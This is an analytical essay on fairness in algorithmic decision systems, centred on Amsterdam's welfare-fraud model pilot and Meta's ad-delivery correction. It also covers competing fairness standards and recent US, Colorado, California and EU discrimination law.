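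The measure can hide a disparity when base rates differ. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of everyone in each group in the table, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. The problem would be much smaller among ordinary applicants. Few people in either group need investigating, so the two measures would be almost equal.

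The labels are a more basic problem. In the handbook's decision tree, developers say whether they trust the labels before they reach any recommended measure of false positives, and Amsterdam had good reason not to trust them.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows the idea.

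| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before weighting, the label is more common among non-Western applicants, so any input correlated with nationality helps the model predict it. Weighting makes the label equally common in both groups, so those inputs help much less. Unlike the oversampling in the Mayo study, weighting adds no artificial people to the data. The city needed each person's nationality to set the weights, but still did not give it to the finished model.

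On the earlier applications, reweighting made the false positive share nearly equal for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Reweighting widened other gaps. The false discovery rate already disfavoured Dutch applicants, and the difference became substantially larger. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that gap grew too. The city missed this because its bias tests did not cover parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this type of problem. For example, a model balanced by migration background could still treat migrant women unfairly, and testing one characteristic at a time would not show it.

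The tests that Lighthouse Reports obtained compared people by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, but not by income or assets. So they can't show how much of the gap by nationality came from differences in wealth, even though the model used assets as an input. Small differences in the results may also be unreliable, because the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures when it reran the analysis.

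### Does closing one gap have to widen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the correction to whack-a-mole, saying that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the share flagged, or in both. This claim is stronger than the theorems support. They rule out equalising all these measures at once, but they don't prevent several gaps from shrinking together.

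The first model's figures are enough to show this. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants before and after two hypothetical changes.

| Measure | First model | Half of all mistakes corrected | A quarter of non-Dutch flags dropped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
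| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |

In the first change, better information lets the city correct half of the wrong flags and half of the missed cases in each group. All four gaps shrink. Even a perfect model would flag the groups at different rates, but the gap would be about 13 points instead of the original 18.5.

The second change uses no new information. Three gaps still shrink and the other stays the same, because dropping flags at random removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion. But the model would flag 44% of the non-Dutch cases that needed investigating instead of 59%, and the groups would differ more among people it did not flag. Ignoring evidence about one nationality would be hard to defend as policy, but the example is enough to disprove the claim. Amsterdam's results came from the correction the city used, and a different one might have had other side effects.

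### The live pilot

The city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The gaps reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also failed at its main purpose, as investigations increased and were about as likely as before to find a real problem.

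A fairly convincing explanation for the increase in investigations is that the threshold was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. Suppose 70 of 1,000 ordinary Dutch applicants need investigating, and the first model's error rates still hold. The model would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag about 240, whereas caseworkers would have flagged about 70 in all. This example probably exaggerates the problem, since ordinary applicants should be easier to clear than people whom staff already suspected, but it shows how a model that looked tolerable on past investigations could flag far more people than investigators can handle.

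Lighthouse Reports argues that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. That would have reduced investigations, but the city would also have missed more cases. The threshold also does not explain why the gaps changed direction.

The correction may have gone too far, because the city had chosen its weights to fit older cases and the people applying in 2023 may have been different. The staff who judged the flags may also have affected the results, since the pilot's errors resembled those of the caseworkers before it. If staff cleared Dutch people and women more readily, those groups would have more recorded false positives whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. But experts had also judged the first model's flags, and they found the opposite pattern.

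Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%), a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 98 of the women. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

### What people concluded

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

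Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, had called for the city to drop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. This objection would apply even if the model's errors had been perfectly balanced. Its members' earlier advice had persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and remove age, but not to drop the project. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

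An appeal process may not persuade people who object in this way. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending it meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an outside consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff. They have a point, but a model that increases investigations without finding problems more reliably is not worth keeping, even if it is no more biased than the staff. The stronger criticism is that the city stopped measuring the bias that remained and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

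### Meta's housing advertisements

Independent evidence on how systems behave in everyday use is scarce, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes for the public sector. One of the better tests of a correction in use comes from a private company, Facebook's owner Meta.

Even if an advertiser wants to reach everyone in an area, Meta's software decides who sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will click on it. The US government alleged that this skewed the audience for housing advertisements by race and sex. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a correction, the Variance Reduction System. It compares each group's share of the views an advertisement receives with that group's share among eligible users:

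variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

If the eligible audience is 42% Black and 58% White, and the advertisement's views are 62% Black and 38% White, the variance is ½ × (20 + 20) = 20%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the shares of views closer to the shares of the eligible audience. Meta estimates race from surname and postcode. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

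Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running each advertisement twice and labelling only one copy as housing, which switched on the correction. The racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the correction and below 10% in all 18 with it. The auditors had to estimate the eligible shares from the corrected advertisements, which makes the system look better, but the change was large and consistent.

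Across the tests of race and sex, the correction also cut the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests of an advertisement for a hair product, which Meta's software showed mostly to Black women, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. The groups became more equal in those tests partly because fewer people saw it.

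The settlement's measure can't detect this, because it counts views instead of people. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it seemed to have a smaller effect. The hair advertisement's audience was 43% to 44% Black when the auditors labelled it as housing, 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 60% to 65% with no correction. This comparison used only one advertisement, so it is weak evidence about other advertisements.

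Imana and colleagues also tried dividing each advertisement's budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most tests, the equal split reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Few advertisers know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would probably have to divide the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes.

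## Which standard should apply: rival proposals and the law

Amsterdam and Meta tried to close gaps between groups defined by nationality, race or sex, but not between richer and poorer people. Researchers disagree about whether they should have tried to close that gap too. Some would leave any accurate system alone. Others would test for gaps by poverty as well as race, and still others think comparing groups is the wrong way to judge a system. In practice, developers mostly test for gaps that could get them sued, so the law strongly influences which gaps anyone measures.

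### Is accurate prediction already fair?

On one view, a lender is fair if it predicts default as accurately as it can and applies the same threshold to everyone. Applicants with the same risk get the same decision, and the lender did not cause the differences in risk between applicants.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticises this view and traces it to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1957 described discrimination as a taste that employers give up profit to satisfy. An employer who hires a weaker White candidate over a stronger Black one loses money, so by this definition an employer who maximises profit cannot be discriminating. A well-known test of police searches uses the same reasoning. If searches of White drivers' cars turn up drugs more often than searches of Black drivers' cars, the police could find more drugs by searching more White drivers, which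 suggests bias against Black drivers.

Kasy's objection starts from an invented case in which a company uses software to predict which employees will add most to profits if promoted. The software passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that Lakisha is more likely to have children and Jamal is more likely to be caring for elderly relatives, which would limit their work outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the software does not discriminate, since it maximises profit as intended. Kasy concludes that most fairness measures protect the employer's interests and not those of the people being assessed.

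The paper also argues that fairness measures stop conflicting when profits are maximal. This is true only for an employer who already knows how well each candidate will perform. An employer who makes the most profitable use of imperfect information can still have large gaps in error rates. COMPAS was wrong about roughly 35% of the defendants in ProPublica's data. At that error rate, Kasy's formula would allow a gap in false positive rates of more than 100 percentage points, so it rules out no possible gap.

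### Testing for poverty as well as race

The smallest change to current practice would be to add SES to the attributes that auditors test. An auditor who already compares error rates for Black and White applicants would also compare them for richer and poorer applicants, and then for combinations of race and SES. A system can pass the separate tests for race and SES and still treat some of the combined groups badly. This invented example gives false positive rates for the four combined groups, each with the same number of honest benefit claimants.

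| | Higher SES | Lower SES | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White claimants | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Black claimants | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The main attraction of this approach is that it finds harm to poor people of every race, using methods auditors already know. It can also lead to changes. Narayanan cites a British police force that altered its Harm Assessment Risk Tool because of concern that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

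Small samples are the main practical problem. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 5,000 patients, of whom 500 are Black and 150 are both Black and poor. If 10% of those 150 develop the disease, the group's false negative rate depends on 15 people. If the model misses five of them, the measured rate is 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. Adding categories also increases the number of false alarms. Five racial groups, four SES bands and two sexes make 40 combinations, and testing each at the usual 5% significance level would flag about two of them even if the system treated everyone alike.

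The choice of SES measure can also determine the result. In the smaller Mayo cohort, one model's gap was nearly four times as large when measured with the Minnesota ADI as with HOUSES. A developer who could choose the measure afterwards could pick the one that showed the smallest gap. Auditors should therefore name the measure, and the few combinations they care most about, before they see the results.

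Treating SES exactly like race would also be a mistake for some measures. A lender has good reason to consider an applicant's income but not their race. Requiring equal approval rates for rich and poor applicants would lead it to give some poor applicants loans they could not repay. It makes more sense to compare how often the lender refuses people in each group who would have repaid.

### Counting the effect on people's lives

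Kasy would rather judge a system by what it does to people's welfare, an approach developed with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe. For each person, an analyst estimates two outcomes: how well off the person would be if the system selected them, and how well off they would be if it did not. The analyst then calculates

social welfare = the average of v(Y)

Y is a person's welfare under the system's decisions, and v is a function that rises more and more slowly as Y increases. An extra dollar therefore counts for more if it goes to someone poor.

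Suppose a job-training programme has one place left. One applicant earns $20,000 a year and would earn $24,000 after the course. Another earns $80,000 and would earn $90,000. The second would gain more money. But if v is the logarithm, a common choice, the first applicant's gain counts as 0.18 and the second's as 0.12, so the place should go to the first.

This standard can reverse a conventional audit's finding. In another of Kasy's invented cases, a university admits students by predicted grades but sets a different threshold for underrepresented minorities. A White applicant, John, complains, and an auditor finds the system biased because it treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently. Kasy would instead compare how admission would change each applicant's life. That would often favour minority applicants, because they are worse off on average. But if John came from a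 poor family and the minority applicant from a rich one, it might favour John.

This approach takes account of how much each decision helps or harms someone, which an error rate does not. It also requires much more information. If a system refuses everyone below a threshold, there is no evidence of how approval would have affected them, as Kasy acknowledges. An agency could find out by approving some applicants near the threshold at random. The calculation also assumes that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else, which is doubtful for jail or policing.

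Someone also has to decide what counts as welfare and how much extra weight the worst-off should get. A welfare office might reasonably make those choices in public. It is less clear whether a bank should make them, or how much profit it should give up as a result. Kasy allows for a compromise that gives some weight to profits, but choosing that weight is a political judgement.

### Measuring the conditions behind the gap

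*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure the conditions people live in. It defines a social determinant as a feature of a place or institution, shaped by social forces, that everyone there shares. School funding per pupil qualifies, but a postcode does not because it is only a label. The distinction helps identify conditions that a government can improve, such as the quality of a district's schools.

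Their evidence shows that people of the same race and sex can differ widely in income and in when they are first screened for cancer. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In a Midwestern health system, White women in poor areas had their first recorded breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both. Some of the screening difference could reflect an older population in the poorer areas, or earlier screenings that the records missed.

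They also tested what happens within different areas when a developer enforces statistical parity by race. They trained models on American census data to predict who had a high income. Before they enforced parity, the share of people one simple model predicted to have a high income differed by up to 13 percentage points between racial groups. Enforcing parity cut this gap to 1.2 points and reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 74.2%. The results with parity enforced looked different when split by how deprived each area was.

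| Deprivation of area | African American | White | Asian | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69.7% | 69.3% | 69.0% | 0.8 points |
| Middle | 64.2% | 62.0% | 58.3% | 5.9 points |
| High | 54.5% | 56.6% | 45.5% | 11.1 points |

The percentages are the shares predicted to have a high income, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. Asian people had the lowest share in every type of area, but their overall share was almost the same as everyone else's. This can happen only if proportionally more of them live in the less deprived areas, where the model predicts high incomes more often. In five of the six models that Tang and colleagues corrected, the gap was widest in the most deprived areas. Giving the models the deprivation score as an input did not reliably help.

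The test is a good warning against relying on one overall figure, but it does not show that the correction caused the gaps within areas, because the paper does not report the earlier gaps. No one used the models to make decisions about people, so the harm is also hypothetical.

In Tang and colleagues' model of college admissions, a racial quota can require non-minority applicants from a poor region to score higher than minority applicants from a rich region. They argue that this becomes more likely as the regions become more equal. But their proof assumes that, within each racial group, the college admits the same share of applicants from both regions. If it instead admitted each group's highest scorers, the non-minority applicants from the poor region would always need the higher score, however unequal the regions were.

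Tang and colleagues propose "social determinant parity", which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation in much the same way as ordinary parity compares them across races. For an audit, then, area deprivation seems to be just one more group to compare. Tang and colleagues argue that deprivation is a condition people share across racial groups, and that the aim should be to find its causes, not to make a model ignore it. That is a fair point about remedies, but responsibility for them is hard to assign because organisations differ in what they can do. A hospital can send a mobile screening van to a poor district, for example, but a lender can do little about the district's schools.

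### Judging the whole institution

Narayanan points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, there would still be a debate about whether a state should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, using a score they can hardly challenge. On this view, comparing groups leaves out the most important questions, including whether the tool works, who chose its goals and whether people can appeal.

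Hiring software is Narayanan's main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. Software that chose applicants at random would usually pass a bias audit, even though it would make them perform for a camera for no good reason.

Looking at the whole institution also reveals options that do not involve the model. A welfare office might do more good by helping more people than by paying for a better model to choose whom to help. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo that identifies conditions under which this is true. An employer could recruit in places it has neglected instead of adjusting its screening software.

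Narayanan argues that other disputes belong in democratic politics. In 2016, journalists looked at which areas got free same-day delivery from Amazon, and found that these areas included more than double the share of White residents that they did of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. A fairness measure cannot settle how far a company should make up for a history of segregation.

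This is the most complete of the proposals and the hardest to apply. A journalist or a court can act on an error rate, but there is no set threshold for "a well-designed institution". Narayanan concedes that public pressure over discrimination led to changes at Meta, Amazon and the British police. A tool that works and has a good appeals process can also be biased. The hospital algorithm predicted cost quite well, and few patients would have known there was anything to appeal. Leaving the question to politics is also risky, because discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from majorities.

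### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, as when a bank sets a higher credit-score threshold for Black applicants. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that the employer or lender meant to discriminate. European law has a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

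A disparate-impact case about hiring has up to three steps. Rejected applicants first show that a practice causes a racial gap. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap.

Suppose CV-screening software passes 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is 35 ÷ 50 = 70%. Under a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. The law therefore starts from something close to statistical parity, but lets the employer defend the software by showing that its predictions are accurate. The law also encourages a search for better designs. For the hospital algorithm, predicting illness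 directly was a workable alternative to predicting cost.

### Why correcting for race can itself be illegal

The ban on disparate treatment protects White people too, so a correction that treats people differently by race may break the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the White and Hispanic firefighters who had scored well enough. The city could not justify its decision by fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit without strong evidence that it would have lost one. In 2023 the Court also ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

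The legal risk of a correction probably depends on where it uses race. Setting separate thresholds for Black and White applicants carries the most risk, and in 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race. Choosing a better label or collecting fuller records is much safer, because race plays no part in the score. Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, falls in between. It uses group membership to train the model but not to score anyone, and American courts have not settled whether that is allowed. According to Narayanan, Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness corrections might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way.

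Corrections for poverty face fewer legal obstacles than corrections for race. American law gives poor people little special protection, but it also does little to stop a college or lender from favouring them. An organisation that wants to narrow a racial gap may therefore find it legally safer to correct for low income or wealth, even if that closes only part of the gap.

### American federal policy since April 2025

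In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed. According to the order, the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race to keep their workforces racially balanced. One supporter, O'Neil (2026), wrote in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'* that the administration was correcting the law.

Agencies have since been removing the rules. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department said it would treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission,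 which enforces workplace discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

A presidential order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, so people can still sue on those grounds, as Derek Mobley is doing against Workday. But the Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under the disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, such as schools and transit agencies. Only the government can enforce those rules, so when an agency repeals them, people often have no other way to challenge disparate impact under federal law.

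In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rewritten Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its November 2025 proposal would have ended disparate-impact claims under the regulation, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The bureau has also withdrawn a 2020 guide for lenders wanting to run such programmes, calling it outdated after the rule change (Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*).

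The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them, says the bureau eliminated or narrowed three longstanding protections. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a widening legal battle. States can also act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest over its use of college default rates.

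### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state law on automated decisions in 2024. It would have required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

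Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly gives people information and a chance to object. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. An organisation must tell people that it uses an automated system. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask it to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have authority to overrule the system and must not simply defer to it.

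These rights address part of Narayanan's complaint about appeals, but an organisation has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large loophole. The law contains no general duty to test for bias, by race or by income. It excludes fraud-prevention technology and exempts most hospitals and health insurers from its main duties, which would therefore not apply to many systems like Rotterdam's fraud model and the hospital algorithm. Colorado's existing discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, and the new law divides liability between developers and the organisations that use their products.

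The state is still writing the detailed rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least a year to comply after the final version appears (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

California's regulations start on the same day. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the regulations apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions software is exempt, but only if it works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. That condition comes closer than anything in Colorado's law to requiring evidence that a tool works.

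### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes more duties. Its "high-risk" category includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and public benefits. Developers of these systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies, and companies that score people for credit or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. Under strict conditions, the act allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias.

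These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including one on AI that exploits a person's "social or economic situation" to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. This is an unusually direct reference to poverty, but the prohibition concerns manipulation, so it would not cover an ordinary credit score that makes more mistakes about poor people.

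### Why the law protects race and seldom protects poverty

Most countries have joined a 1965 United Nations convention against racial discrimination, and no comparable treaty covers poverty. This is largely because governments openly used race to enslave, segregate and exclude people, who could not escape by changing their race. Poverty is harder to define and can be temporary. Market economies also allocate most things by ability to pay, so a general ban on disadvantaging poor people would affect rents, prices and almost every loan.

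In a 1973 case about unequal school funding in Texas, the US Supreme Court refused to give poor people the constitutional protection it gives racial minorities. Some laws offer narrower protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, and some states and cities ban landlords from rejecting tenants because they pay with housing vouchers.

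France went further in 2016 by banning discrimination based on a person's particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation, if the vulnerability is apparent or known to the discriminator. That wording applies more clearly to a landlord who turns away someone who looks poor than to software that never receives a measure of poverty. The European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination on grounds that include "social origin" and "property", but only in connection with the other rights it protects, such as family life and a fair trial.

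### What the law leads developers to test

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. The auditor must compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require a comparison by income, or evidence that the software picks good employees. A vendor can meet the requirement without learning whether its product rejects good applicants from poor areas more often than equally good applicants from rich ones.

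In most of the United States, a system that made twice as many mistakes about poor applicants as about rich ones would break no general discrimination law if its error rates at each income level were the same for every race. But if poverty is more common in one racial group, the same mistakes can also produce a racial gap, and disparate impact law has given members of that group a way to challenge them. The federal retreat weakens this indirect protection and gives companies less reason to look for the gap. Poor White applicants could rarely use this protection even before the retreat, though the same system may serve them just as badly.
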